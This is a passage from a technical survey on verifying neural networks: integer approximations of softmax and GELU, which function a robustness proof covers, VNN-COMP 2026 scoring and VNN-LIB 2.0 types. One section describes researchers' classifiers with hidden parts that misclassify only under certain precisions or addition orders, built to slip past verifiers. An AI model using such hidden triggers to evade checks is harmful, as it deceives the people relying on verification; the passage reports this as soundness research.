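Kim and colleagues call this function i-exp and report a largest error of 0.0019. The printed coefficients give 0.0021, near r = −0.14, probably because they were rounded for print. A proof should use the error of the coefficients that actually run. i-exp also decreases slightly at some points. It returns 0.50014 at x = −ln 2 but 0.50009 just above it, so a slightly higher score can receive a slightly smaller weight.

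The relative error of i-exp stays between −0.31% and +0.25% for every x, since the shift doesn't change it. In the worst case, some exponentials in the same row are 0.25% too large and the others 0.31% too small, which changes each softmax weight by at most about 0.0014 if the rest of the computation is exact.

The accuracy of i-exp depends on how ln 2 is rounded to an integer. At a scale of 0.05, ln 2 is 13.86 steps. The published algorithm rounds this down to 13, so i-exp returns 0.118 at x = −2, 13% too low. Rounding to 14 gives 0.136. The error grows with z, which C libraries avoid by splitting ln 2 into two parts. The 32-bit sums in I-BERT can have a much finer scale. At 0.001, ln 2 is 693.15 steps, and rounding down to 693 makes i-exp return 0.1349.

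### Integer division in softmax

The last step of softmax divides each exponential by their sum. I-BERT's published algorithm writes this as a plain quotient, but integer division would return 0 whenever the exponential is smaller than the sum. Li and Gu (2022), in *I-ViT*, a method for vision transformers, spell out a usable version. With integer exponentials E_i and k output bits, the output code is

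(⌊2ᴹ/Σ_j E_j⌋ · E_i) shifted right by M − (k − 1) bits,

and its scale is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

For the scores 12 and 10 from the first section, at scale 0.05 and with constants rounded to the nearest whole number, i-exp gives the codes 1,113 and 152, which add up to 1,265. With M = 31 and k = 8, the common factor is 1,697,615. Multiplying each code by this factor and shifting right by 24 bits gives output codes 112 and 15, which represent 0.875 and 0.117. The exact weights are 0.881 and 0.119.

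The shift always rounds down, so the outputs add up to 127/128. As in LiteRT's 8-bit softmax, many equal scores can all receive a weight of 0. 197 equal scores are enough for this to happen, and vision transformers commonly process an image as 197 tokens. *I-Segmenter* (Sassoon, Szczepanski and Poreba, 2025), an integer-only network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, keeps softmax in 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

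Another failure occurs if the sum of exponentials is too large. With M = 31, a sum above 2³¹ makes the common factor 0, so every weight is also 0. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, found this failure in an object-detection network. When they replaced only softmax with Li and Gu's version, the accuracy of their smallest model fell from 42.0 to 5.5 points. Before the division, they then shifted the exponentials to the right by a number of bits chosen for each attention block from sample data, and accuracy recovered to 41.8.

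A shift chosen from samples does not guarantee that every input stays in range. Le and colleagues also clamp the denominator between 1 and 2³¹ − 1, so the factor can't become 0, but the weights could still be wrong if an unusual input reached the clamp. A proof would have to bound the sum for every input in the region it covers.

### I-BERT's reported accuracy

Kim and colleagues measured the largest error of three GELU approximations over inputs from −4 to 4. It was 0.018 for i-GELU, slightly more for the sigmoid form of GELU, and 0.068 for a cruder formula that replaces the sigmoid with a clipped straight line. They then fine-tuned the integer version of RoBERTa on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 86.0 to 86.3 for the base model and from 89.0 to 89.5 for the large one.

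In a separate test on four of the tasks, the large model averaged 92.7 with i-GELU and 92.3 with exact GELU in floating point. Kim and colleagues had no explanation for this advantage, which may reflect variation between training runs.

They measured accuracy with a PyTorch implementation and speed with separate, custom integer code on an NVIDIA T4 GPU, where BERT ran 2.4 to 4.0 times as fast as in 32-bit floating point.

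A model's name doesn't show whether it uses integer arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists an I-BERT setting called quant_mode, which is off by default, so the model stays unquantized until a programmer turns it on. Sassoon and colleagues found that two common engines, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, often fall back to 32-bit floating point for parts of a quantized network. They had to use the TVM compiler to enforce integer operations throughout, and the translation slightly reduced accuracy.

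### Shifts instead of polynomials

Li and Gu designed their exponential, ShiftExp, to avoid even the multiplications in a quadratic. It converts to base 2 by multiplying x by 1.4375 (1.0111 in binary) instead of log₂ e ≈ 1.4427. The hardware does this by adding x and x/2 and subtracting x/16, using shifts for both divisions. ShiftExp then splits the result into a whole number −q and a fraction f between −1 and 0, replaces 2ᶠ with the straight line 1 + f/2, and shifts by q bits.

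At x = −2, the base-2 exponent is −2.875, so q = 2 and f = −0.875. The line gives 0.5625 and the shift gives 0.1406. The following relative errors are for exact arithmetic:

| x | i-exp | ShiftExp |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.28% | +5.6% |
| −2 | −0.26% | +3.9% |
| −10 | +0.10% | +9.2% |

ShiftExp uses the same line that FLAMIA starts from, which is up to 6.1% too high, and its rounded value of log₂ e adds an error that grows as x becomes more negative. i-exp has no such drift in exact arithmetic. If one token should have half of the attention weight and ShiftExp makes the other tokens' exponentials 6% too large, the first token's weight falls by about 0.015, ten times the bound for i-exp.

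For GELU, Li and Gu start from the sigmoid form. They write its constant, 1.702, as 1.1011 in binary, or 1.6875, which again needs only shifts and additions. If p = 1.6875x and m is the largest p in the vector being processed, their ShiftGELU computes the sigmoid as

exp(p − m)/(exp(p − m) + exp(−m)).

In exact arithmetic m cancels, but with an approximate exponential it doesn't, so one neuron's output depends on the others in the vector. A verifier that treats GELU as a function of one variable would therefore model it incorrectly.

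The dependence can be severe because the code also limits how negative the base-2 exponent may become. The figures below are for a limit of −23, which Sassoon and colleagues use as a starting point, without integer rounding. If the largest input in the vector is 5, ShiftGELU returns about −0.020 at x = −3, where the true value is −0.004. If the largest input is 12, both exponentials at x = −3 reach the limit and become equal, so the sigmoid is ½ and the output is −1.5. Every input below about 2.5 is halved in the same way, so a single large activation can turn most of the GELU curve into the line x/2.

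### Four integer GELUs in a detection transformer

Sassoon and colleagues found this limit too restrictive and multiplied it by a factor λ, set to 6. They tested both versions after calibrating the quantization on a single image, without retraining. In their small model, the relaxed limit reduced the root-mean-square error of GELU from 414 to 14. Segmentation accuracy, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 0.92% to 40.87%, compared with 45.89% in floating point. In the smallest model, accuracy hardly changed, going from 32.06% to 32.60%.

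Le and colleagues instead removed the dependence on the largest input. They compute the sigmoid as 1/(1 + exp(−p)) for positive p and as exp(p)/(1 + exp(p)) for negative p. The exponential's input is never positive, so they don't need to subtract the maximum. They call this version SD-ShiftGELU, for "sign-dependent".

They compared it with three other integer GELUs in LW-DETR, a detection transformer they had modified slightly to suit integer hardware. The four versions used the same trained weights, calibration data, activation ranges and bit widths, and everything except GELU stayed in floating point. Accuracy is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, on COCO, a dataset of photographs with 80 kinds of object. EIQ-DETR is an earlier integer-only detection transformer.

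| Model | Floating point | I-ViT | I-Segmenter | EIQ-DETR | SD-ShiftGELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 42.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Small | 46.4 | 8.2 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| Medium | 50.8 | 2.1 | 44.5 | 49.3 | 50.1 |

The detector failed when it used I-ViT's GELU. On real activations from the first encoder block, that GELU had a root-mean-square error of 1.076, compared with 0.560 for I-Segmenter's version, 0.043 for EIQ-DETR's and 0.025 for SD-ShiftGELU. Because the setup was controlled, GELU was clearly the cause of the failure. However, Le and colleagues simulated the arithmetic and did not run the network on an integer-only chip.

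i-GELU wasn't part of the comparison. In exact arithmetic, SD-ShiftGELU's largest error is about 0.025, near |x| = 2.25, which is somewhat worse than i-GELU's 0.018. It inherits most of this from the sigmoid form.

### Accuracy and worst-case error

Li and Gu had seen no sign of such a failure in their own experiments. After fine-tuning, the seven image classifiers they tested stayed within 0.3 percentage points of their floating-point accuracy on ImageNet, and four of them improved slightly. With I-BERT's polynomials, the same models lost between 0.74 and 1.34 points.

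Li and Gu attribute the polynomials' accuracy losses mainly to i-GELU, because it approximates only a limited interval. The formula doesn't support this explanation very well, since i-GELU returns x or 0 outside the interval, where its error quickly becomes smaller than it is inside. Some of the loss may come from the integer implementation or from how well each network adapted during fine-tuning. In softmax, replacing ShiftExp with the far more accurate polynomial still lowered accuracy by 0.12 points in one model and 0.22 in another.

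Higher task accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a closer approximation. Task accuracy, perplexity and root-mean-square error are all averages over test inputs, so they do not bound the worst-case error. A large error remains possible on inputs missing from the test set, and I-ViT's GELU failed when the activations changed.

A worst-case error bound for i-GELU is easy to find but may be too large to use. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds 3,000 GELU outputs with weights of 0.04 or −0.04. If every output is off by 0.018 in the most harmful direction, the sum is off by about 2.2. If the errors have random signs, the sum is typically off by only about 0.04. Test accuracy mostly reflects the random-sign case, but a transfer argument based only on the bound for each neuron has to cover the worst case.

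### One circuit for several functions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUARK*, built one exponential and logarithm circuit that softmax, GELU and layer normalization take turns using. Their softmax avoids division through the identity

softmax(x)_i = exp(x_i − a − ln Σ_j exp(x_j − a)),

where a is the maximum score. They approximate the exponential and the logarithm with quadratics and use shifts to change base.

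To change base, Zhao and colleagues approximate log₂ e as 1.4375 and ln 2 as 0.6875. The product of these constants should be 1 but is 0.988, so the formula divides by slightly less than the sum of exponentials, and the gap widens as the sum grows. For 197 equal scores, the published approximations give weights that add up to about 1.066 before rounding to integers. A verifier that assumes the weights sum to 1 would be wrong about this circuit even with unlimited precision.

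For GELU, they use the fact that a sigmoid is the first output of a two-element softmax:

GELU(x) ≈ x·softmax(0, −1.702x)₁ for |x| < 2.4, and max(x, 0) otherwise.

The boundary between the two approximations lies where their absolute errors are equal. Because the errors have opposite signs, the output jumps there by the sum of their sizes. At x = 2.4, it rises from about 2.360 to 2.4, and the true value, 2.380, is midway between them. GELU is continuous, so the bound on its slope does not hold for the approximation at ±2.4.

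One printed version of the GELU formula also has an extra factor of 1.702 in front, which contradicts the formula it comes from. The extra factor is presumably a misprint, since it would give 3.29 at x = 2, and is another reason to take e from the circuit or code.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight vision models on ImageNet with 8-bit weights and activations and no retraining. Accuracy fell by between 0.24 and 0.92 percentage points. They implemented the design on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and report that sharing cut the hardware needed for the nonlinear functions by more than half compared with earlier designs.

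### Tables throughout the network

A network that rounds to 8 bits before each activation can use lookup tables. *INT8 Transformers for Inference Acceleration* (2022) describes a version of BERT that uses integer tables for GELU and the exponential, and binary search for divisions and roots. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) extends the use of tables to training.

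These transformers store each tensor (an array of values) as 8-bit whole numbers C with a shared exponent n, so each value is C·2ⁿ. About 30 exponents occur in practice, so a GELU table with one row of 256 entries per exponent takes 7,680 bytes. Each entry is GELU(C·2ⁿ)/2ⁿ, rounded to a whole number. Softmax reads its exponentials from a similar table, then computes one integer reciprocal per row of its input. Layer normalization still calculates its square root step by step.

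GELU(x) is never larger than x in absolute value, so the result always fits in the table and rounding is the only source of error. The table's output is within half a step, or 2ⁿ/2, of GELU at the stored input.

However, the step size depends on the exponent n. With n = −6, the stored values reach almost 2, and the table returns 54/64, or 0.844, at x = 1. With n = −3, the stored values reach almost 16, and the table returns 0.875 at x = 1. With n = 0, the stored values reach 127, and the table returns 1 at x = 1. The exponent depends on the largest value in the tensor, so here too one neuron's activation can change another's. A verifier could handle each exponent as a separate case, but it would also have to prove which exponents can occur in its input region.

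Shalby and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The floating-point model reached 99.1% accuracy. Converting only the linear layers to 8-bit integers reduced this to 95.9%. Accuracy was 96.1% when softmax, GELU and layer normalization were also converted to integers, so the approximations did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

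Shalby and colleagues also compared the 8-bit network with the original before fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between their internal values was 0.977 at the start, 0.83 after the first of 12 blocks, 0.64 after the third and below 0.01 after the sixth. They attribute this drift to the linear layers. The two computations differ so much by the middle of the network that their similarity can't justify transferring a result from one network to the other.

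Fine-tuning restored accuracy by adapting the weights to integer arithmetic. The results for I-BERT and I-ViT also come from fine-tuned weights. A verifier that combines such weights with exact GELU and softmax analyzes a network that differs from both the original model and the one that achieved the reported accuracy.

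## Which function a verification claim is about

Suppose an engineer trains a small image classifier with sigmoid activations, exports it to an ONNX file, runs a verifier on the file and ships the network in a phone app. The statement "this network is robust around this image" could then refer to any of five objects, which need not compute the same function:

| Object | What it determines | What it leaves open |
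|---|---|---|
| Real-valued formula | One exact output for every real input | All arithmetic |
| ONNX file | Weights, operators and their connections | Order of operations, algorithm for each activation |
| Reference run of the file | Outputs of one runtime version on one machine | Other versions, machines and settings |
| Compiled program | Number formats, tables, fused operations | Which processor runs each part |
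| Run on a given device | The bits the user gets | Other devices, and sometimes the next run |

### From formula to device

The formula is the smooth network defined by the saved weights, which the training code alone does not determine. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, cites an experiment in which accuracy differed by 2.9% when the same training run was repeated on different platforms.

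The ONNX file stores those weights, a graph of operators and the version of the operator set. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes the file's semantics as mathematical, with each node applying its operator to input tensors to produce output tensors. Since every stored weight is an exact real number, anyone can read the file as a function over the reals. This function may differ slightly from the one defined on paper. For example, the sigmoid form of GELU uses the constant 1.702, but the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.70200002.

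Some ONNX operators are poorly defined even over the reals. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked the documentation in 2024, the entry for convolution had a one-sentence description and no formula, and other entries referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. Exporting a network to ONNX is also largely manual and unverified, so the exported file may contain mistakes that the original program does not.

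A reference run removes much of this ambiguity, because a runtime uses a specific order of operations and a specific algorithm for the sigmoid. But these may depend on more than the version number. A runtime can compute a convolution with explicit loops, as a matrix multiplication, or with faster methods that round differently. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, programmers can fix the method in PyTorch and Keras but not in ONNX Runtime. Runtimes also fuse layers. To fuse a convolution with the normalization after it, a runtime multiplies their constants in advance and rounds the products, so the program no longer uses the weights in the file.

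The compiled program on the phone can differ much more. The Apple Neural Engine, for example, uses a table in place of the sigmoid, with a measured error of up to 0.0034. The number format can change too. Bryngelson found that Apple's compiler accepts a 32-bit floating-point label, but the engine still multiplies in 16 bits. The engine keeps sums in a wider format, so it adds up 16,000 ones correctly, whereas a 16-bit running total would get stuck near 2,000.

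Finally, the network may not run on the Neural Engine. An app can request the engine, but Apple's Core ML framework treats the request as a hint and does not report which processor ran which part, so the engineer cannot tell from the app which processor's version of sigmoid a user's phone computed. At z = 3, where the ideal sigmoid is 0.9526, the engine's measured error allows any output from 0.9492 to 0.9560, while ordinary CPU code would be accurate to about six digits.

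### Proofs and counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2026

In the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, a single set of results can refer to two functions. Each tool receives an ONNX file, a time limit and a property file, which describes a violation as a set of conditions on the input and output. The tool returns "unsat" if it concludes that no input meets the conditions, or "sat" if it finds one that does, which it must submit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

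The organizers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so a tool that claims a violation has to prove it, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The organizers run the network on the tool's counterexample, and if the violation is genuine, every tool that answered "unsat" is wrong.

One of the 2026 benchmarks has 72 properties of a classifier for handwritten digits, combined with a second network that distorts the images. The combined network contains sigmoids as well as ReLUs. Six tools gave the same totals:

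| Verdict | Number | Function concerned | Check by the organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsat | 64 | Usually the network over the real numbers | No valid counterexample from another tool |
| Sat | 8 | The network as ONNX Runtime computes it | Running the network on the submitted input |

For a sigmoid network, the first row usually concerns s and the second row e. At least five of the main track's 24 benchmarks contain sigmoid or softmax, and they account for 607 of the track's 3,373 instances. In the other benchmarks, which mostly use ReLU, s and e differ only because of rounding in the rest of the network.

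An "unsat" answer need not be a proof. SobolBox, one of the 13 tools, searches for a network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimization, and answers "unsat" if the outputs it finds are all safe. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox gave 204 of these answers in the main track, and they appear in the same results column as the other tools' proofs.

### The new rule for counterexamples

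The VNN-COMP organizers already recomputed counterexamples in earlier years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some tools submitted counterexamples without outputs, or with outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organizers ignored all submitted outputs and used only the inputs.

Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain why this was a mistake. Suppose a network computes 4.9999x, the input may range from 0 to 1, and an output of at least 5 is a violation. The largest output is 4.9999, so no violation exists. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the output is 5.0004. The tolerance changes the problem, and both "unsat" and "sat" would count as correct.

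In 2026, the input therefore had to meet its conditions exactly. The organizers ran the network on each valid input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. If the output also met its conditions exactly, they classed the counterexample as "correct". If the output missed them by no more than 0.0001, they classed the counterexample as "correct with tolerance". Such a counterexample received full points, but the organizers did not use it to penalize a tool that had answered "unsat".

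The organizers kept this second category because a verifier and ONNX Runtime may round differently. A counterexample that is valid in exact arithmetic can therefore narrowly fail in the reference run, and they did not want to penalize a tool for that. The tolerance is generous for this purpose, at about 840 ulp in 32-bit arithmetic for outputs between 1 and 2.

The rule can still produce odd results close to the boundary. Suppose a violation is an output of at most 0, and consider three submitted inputs:

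| Exact output | ONNX Runtime's output | Category of the counterexample | Penalty for "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | −0.0000001 | Correct | Yes |
| −0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | Correct with tolerance | No |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Correct with tolerance | No |

If the first output is the smallest the network can produce, "unsat" is true of the smooth network, but a tool that gives this answer still loses 150 points. In the second row, the smooth network violates the property, but a tool that answered "unsat" could keep its points. In the third row, two contradictory answers can both receive full points, though only the proof counts as established.

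Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that the reference run is itself a finite-precision computation, so borderline cases may change category with the details of execution. Fixing the runtime makes the verdicts reproducible, but it also makes one version of ONNX Runtime part of the definition of "sat". The reference function may still differ slightly between teams, because the organizers used the CPU of whichever type of machine each team had chosen. These machines had either 32 or 64 virtual processors, and the two types may divide long sums differently.

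### Number types in VNN-LIB 2.0

The property file could in principle specify which function a query is about. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language these files are written in, could not express number types. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, every input and output has a declared type, such as float32 for 32-bit floating point.

The types get their meaning from what the standard calls a network theory, a list of definitions that a model format must supply. These include the set of values each type represents and the function each model computes. For ONNX, each version of the operator set would have its own theory. A solver reads the version from the model file, so the property file does not include it.

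A query of type float32 is about 32-bit inputs and the function that the theory assigns to the model. A query of type real explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function over the real numbers, even though the result may be unsound for the network that runs. The standard includes this option because many existing solvers already work this way, and declaring them all non-compliant would have been impractical.

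The two types also cover different inputs. Infinitely many real numbers lie between 1 and the next 32-bit floating-point number, 1.00000012. An input in this gap can refute a real-valued query even though a 32-bit program could never receive it.

The definition is still incomplete for float32 queries because nobody has written the ONNX part. A working group called SONNX has been developing formal semantics for a subset of ONNX since 2024, but had announced no release date when *VNN-LIB 2.0* appeared in May 2026. Meanwhile, a solver that proves a float32 property must use its own order of additions and its own 32-bit sigmoid. The standard also assigns one function to each model, so it has no obvious way to describe a runtime whose output for the same input can change from one run to the next.

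The competition has mostly moved to VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the main track came with both a 2.0 file and an old one, and tools used the old file when the 2.0 file contained a construct they didn't recognize. The old files don't declare number types.

### Counterexamples within rounding error

Borderline cases are easy to find by searching for them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard trained two small ReLU networks, one on handwritten digits and one on colour photographs. They checked the networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and ran them with five implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU.

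They started from images that the verifier had certified as robust and darkened each one until the verifier only just certified it. The worst input in the allowed region then had almost no margin left. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that input's pixels, staying inside the region, and checked whether the running network's answer changed.

The search covered 320 cases, with 32 images for each of two networks and five implementations, and found an image that contradicted the verifier in 82 of them. All five implementations used the same weights, and the verifier's claim was the same for each, but the number of contradictions depended strongly on the implementation. It was 32 of 64 for Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and only 8 of 64 for matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

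Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, which were too close to the boundary for it to certify. Its looseness acted as an accidental safety margin, but an unreliable one, because they also built networks for which CROWN's claims were also false.

Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger region than necessary as a remedy, because the extra distance has no proved relation to the rounding error. For verifiers that account for floating point, they recommend stating which implementations the results are sound for.

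### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues turn this recommendation into a definition. Let D be the region of inputs, θ the weights, and E the environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software optimizations and the order of operations. They write r(x; θ, E) for the set of all outputs that the environment can produce for input x. Robustness of the deployed network then means that

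z ≥ 0 for every representable x in D and every z in r(x; θ, E),

where z stands for the margin over any other class. The usual definition has a single exact output f(x; θ) in place of the set, and real inputs in place of representable ones.

A property can hold for the smooth network and fail for the deployed one, as Jia and Rinard found. The reverse can also happen. If the exact difference z between two scores is −10⁻⁵⁰, the smooth network violates z ≥ 0, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds z to zero, so the deployed network satisfies it.

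Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds every output of the deployed network. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness with interval arithmetic, rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up so that the interval contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that the floating-point result can fall outside this interval if the deployed program adds the numbers in a different order.

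An example with three significant decimal digits shows why. The numbers 4, 3, 3, 1000 and −1000 add up to 10. If the verifier adds them in this order, every step is exact: 4 + 3 + 3 gives 10, adding 1000 gives 1010, and subtracting 1000 gives 10. Interval arithmetic therefore returns the interval from 10 to 10. A deployed program that starts with 1000 and adds 4 gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Adding 3 twice gives 1003 each time, which also rounds to 1000, and subtracting 1000 leaves 0. The program's output is outside the verifier's interval, even though that interval is correct for the exact sum.

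If the verifier had followed the program's order, it would have computed an interval from 0 to 30, which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that interval arithmetic gives a valid lower bound for all orders if it follows the order with the smallest floating-point result, and a valid upper bound if it follows the order with the largest. But these orders can be hard to find. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that there is probably no efficient method. More advanced verifiers track formulas instead of plain intervals, but for a simple sum their methods reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it, so they have the same weakness.

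### Tests on existing verifiers

To test verifiers in practice, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier for handwritten digits so that it behaves normally in most environments and misclassifies almost everything in others. They added small parts to the network that respond to numerical precision or to the order of additions. With the same weights and images, one altered network reached 98.11% accuracy on a GPU when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% on the same GPU when it processed one at a time.

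They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 test images. A configuration passed if it refused to certify any of them:

| Trigger for the hidden behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, intermediate version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hard version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues built the easy version so that ordinary interval arithmetic would cover the bad output. They attribute the four successes on the intermediate version to luck, such as a verifier happening to compute wider intervals. The hard version is weaker evidence than the others because its hidden behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments they tried. They argue that a sound verifier should still have caught it, since users rarely know every order their software might use.

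These networks were built to deceive, and an ordinary network will not lose 98 points of accuracy because someone changed the batch size. The experiment does not show how often rounding affects ordinary networks. The results matter most to someone who relies on a verifier to accept or reject a network from an untrusted source. That person needs a claim about the deployed network. An ordinary network can also be affected if its rounding errors are unusually large, as in Murray's counterexamples.

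Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the environment always uses the same order of operations, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, bound propagation becomes sound for the deployed network.

Quantization can also remove the differences between implementations in the linear layers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that does the same for floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of 1/16 and all weights are multiples of 1/64, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/1024. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact sum, as long as the hardware's error is less than 1/2048. With either method,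 the sigmoid or GELU between the linear layers still needs its own precise definition.

### The case for claims about the smooth network

A proof about the smooth network is sometimes a better choice than one about the deployed network. It remains valid as long as the weights and the formula stay the same, while a proof about the deployed network may no longer apply after a library update or on a new phone. *VNN-LIB 2.0* follows a similar principle. Its queries constrain the function that a model represents and ignore the internal structure of the file, so nobody has to rewrite a query when an export tool renames or rearranges the nodes.

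Repeating a proof for every device would also multiply the computing time, which can already be long. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and those attempts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

A real-valued proof may also be easier to check. Some verifiers can produce a certificate that a small separate program checks. For networks with piecewise-linear activations, researchers have built a checker that uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs of "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. Anyone could check a certificate once and reuse the result, whatever hardware they have.

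The remaining step is to prove that the implementation stays close to the smooth network. Cordeiro and colleagues consider this as acceptable as verifying the program directly. In their account of larger systems, one proof establishes a property of the network, and another shows that a system is safe with any network that has this property. The second proof applies only if the property holds for the function the system actually calls, so a proof about the smooth network still needs the link to the implementation.

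VNN-LIB 2.0 can express part of this link, because a query may refer to two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network and its quantized version. But it does not convert between types, so a query cannot directly compare a 32-bit output with an 8-bit code. Both networks are ONNX files, so a proof about them does not cover the step from the file to the device.

Dividing the work this way makes sense if the first proof leaves enough margin for the second. An "unsat" verdict shows only that no violation exists. The smallest margin could be 0.25 or 0.0000001, and it was nearly that small for the darkened images. A claim about the smooth network is therefore much more useful if it includes a proved lower bound on the margin.

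### What a precise claim should name

Whichever function it concerns, a verification claim should name the following:

1. The model file, identified by a checksum, and its operator set version.
2. The formula for each activation, including which form of GELU, and the error bound if the verifier used a surrogate.
3. The inputs it covers, whether they are real or only representable numbers, and any scaling or resizing before the network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy varied by 6% across platforms once it included the camera and the image processing.
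4. The arithmetic of the network: real numbers, a floating-point format, or integers with given scales.
5. For a claim about a running network, the runtime, compiler settings, processor and batch size, and whether the proof covers one order of operations or all of them.
6. The proved margin.
7. The kind of evidence, since a search or a statistical estimate is not a proof, and whether the verifier accounts for its own rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, claims floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

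For the engineer's classifier, the first claim might be that the network in the file, computed in real arithmetic with exact sigmoids, keeps every margin above 0.25 for all images within 1/255 of a given one. A second claim might be that ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on a named processor with one thread and one image at a time, computes every class score in that region to within 0.1 of its exact value. A margin can then shrink by at most 0.2, so the running network is also robust. If the best proved bound for a phone's Neural Engine were 0.15 per score, it would allow a margin to shrink by 0.3. The first claim would still be true, but the two together would not prove that the network is robust on the phone.

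## Carrying a proof from the surrogate to the executed function

In the engineer's example, the bounds of 0.1 and 0.15 on the class scores were simply given. A real proof has to build such a bound from the errors of single activations. If the verifier worked with a surrogate p, there are two ways to obtain those errors. One goes through the ideal function s and adds two distances:

|p(z) − e(z)| ≤ |p(z) − s(z)| + |s(z) − e(z)|.

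The other compares p with e directly. This can give a smaller bound, as the opening neuron showed, because the two distances on the right may be largest at different inputs or may partly cancel.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of sigmoids and a single output that must stay positive. The absolute values of the output weights sum to 10, so if every hidden activation is off by at most δ, the output is off by at most 10δ. A verifier has used a surrogate within 0.002 of the sigmoid to prove that the output is at least 0.05 for every input in the region. (A verifier that returns only yes or no can establish this margin if the property it checks is that the output is at least 0.05.) The device's activation is within 0.0034 of the sigmoid, the largest error Bryngelson measured for the Apple Neural Engine's table.

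| Transfer | Error per activation | Output error | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| From p to the ideal sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| From p to the device, through s | 0.0054 | 0.054 | None |
| From the device's own table to the device | 0.00025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

The proof covers the ideal sigmoid but falls 0.004 short of covering the device. The last row shows how to cover the device too. Apart from rounding, the device's activation is piecewise linear, so the engineer can use the device's table as p and run the verifier again. Suppose this run also proves a margin of 0.05. The surrogate and the device now differ only by rounding. If the device rounds each result once to a 16-bit floating-point number, the error is at most about 0.00025, so the proof easily covers the device, however far either function is from the ideal sigmoid.

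Using the table makes the verifier's problem larger. A table with 33 knots has 32 pieces per neuron, whereas roughly 15 well-placed pieces can stay within 0.002 of the sigmoid.

### Errors in deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the errors of one layer change the inputs of the next. Let E be the largest difference between corresponding activations in one layer of the surrogate network and the deployed network. Let A be the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of the next layer, and Λ the steepest slope of p. For a neuron in the next layer, the weighted sums z in the surrogate network and z′ in the deployed one differ by at most A·E. Therefore

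|p(z) − e(z′)| ≤ |p(z) − p(z′)| + |p(z′) − e(z′)| ≤ Λ·A·E + δ.

This argument uses the slope of p but not the slope of e. This is essential because e is often a step function, and no finite slope bounds its jumps. If the segments of the device's table don't quite meet at the knots, p has to join them, and the small jumps become part of δ.

The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, and so is the slope of any line between two points on its curve. With A = 10, each layer therefore multiplies the earlier errors by 2.5 and adds its own. The following table keeps the output weights of the example and leaves out rounding in the weighted sums:

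| Hidden layers | Output error | With δ = 0.0054 | With δ = 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10δ | 0.054 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 35δ | 0.189 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 97.5δ | 0.527 | 0.0244 |
| 4 | 253.75δ | 1.370 | 0.0634 |

With a margin of 0.05, using the device's own table works for up to three hidden layers. In a sigmoid network, errors from earlier layers shrink at each layer if A is below 4. GELU is steeper, with a slope of up to 1.129, so these errors can grow once A exceeds 0.886.

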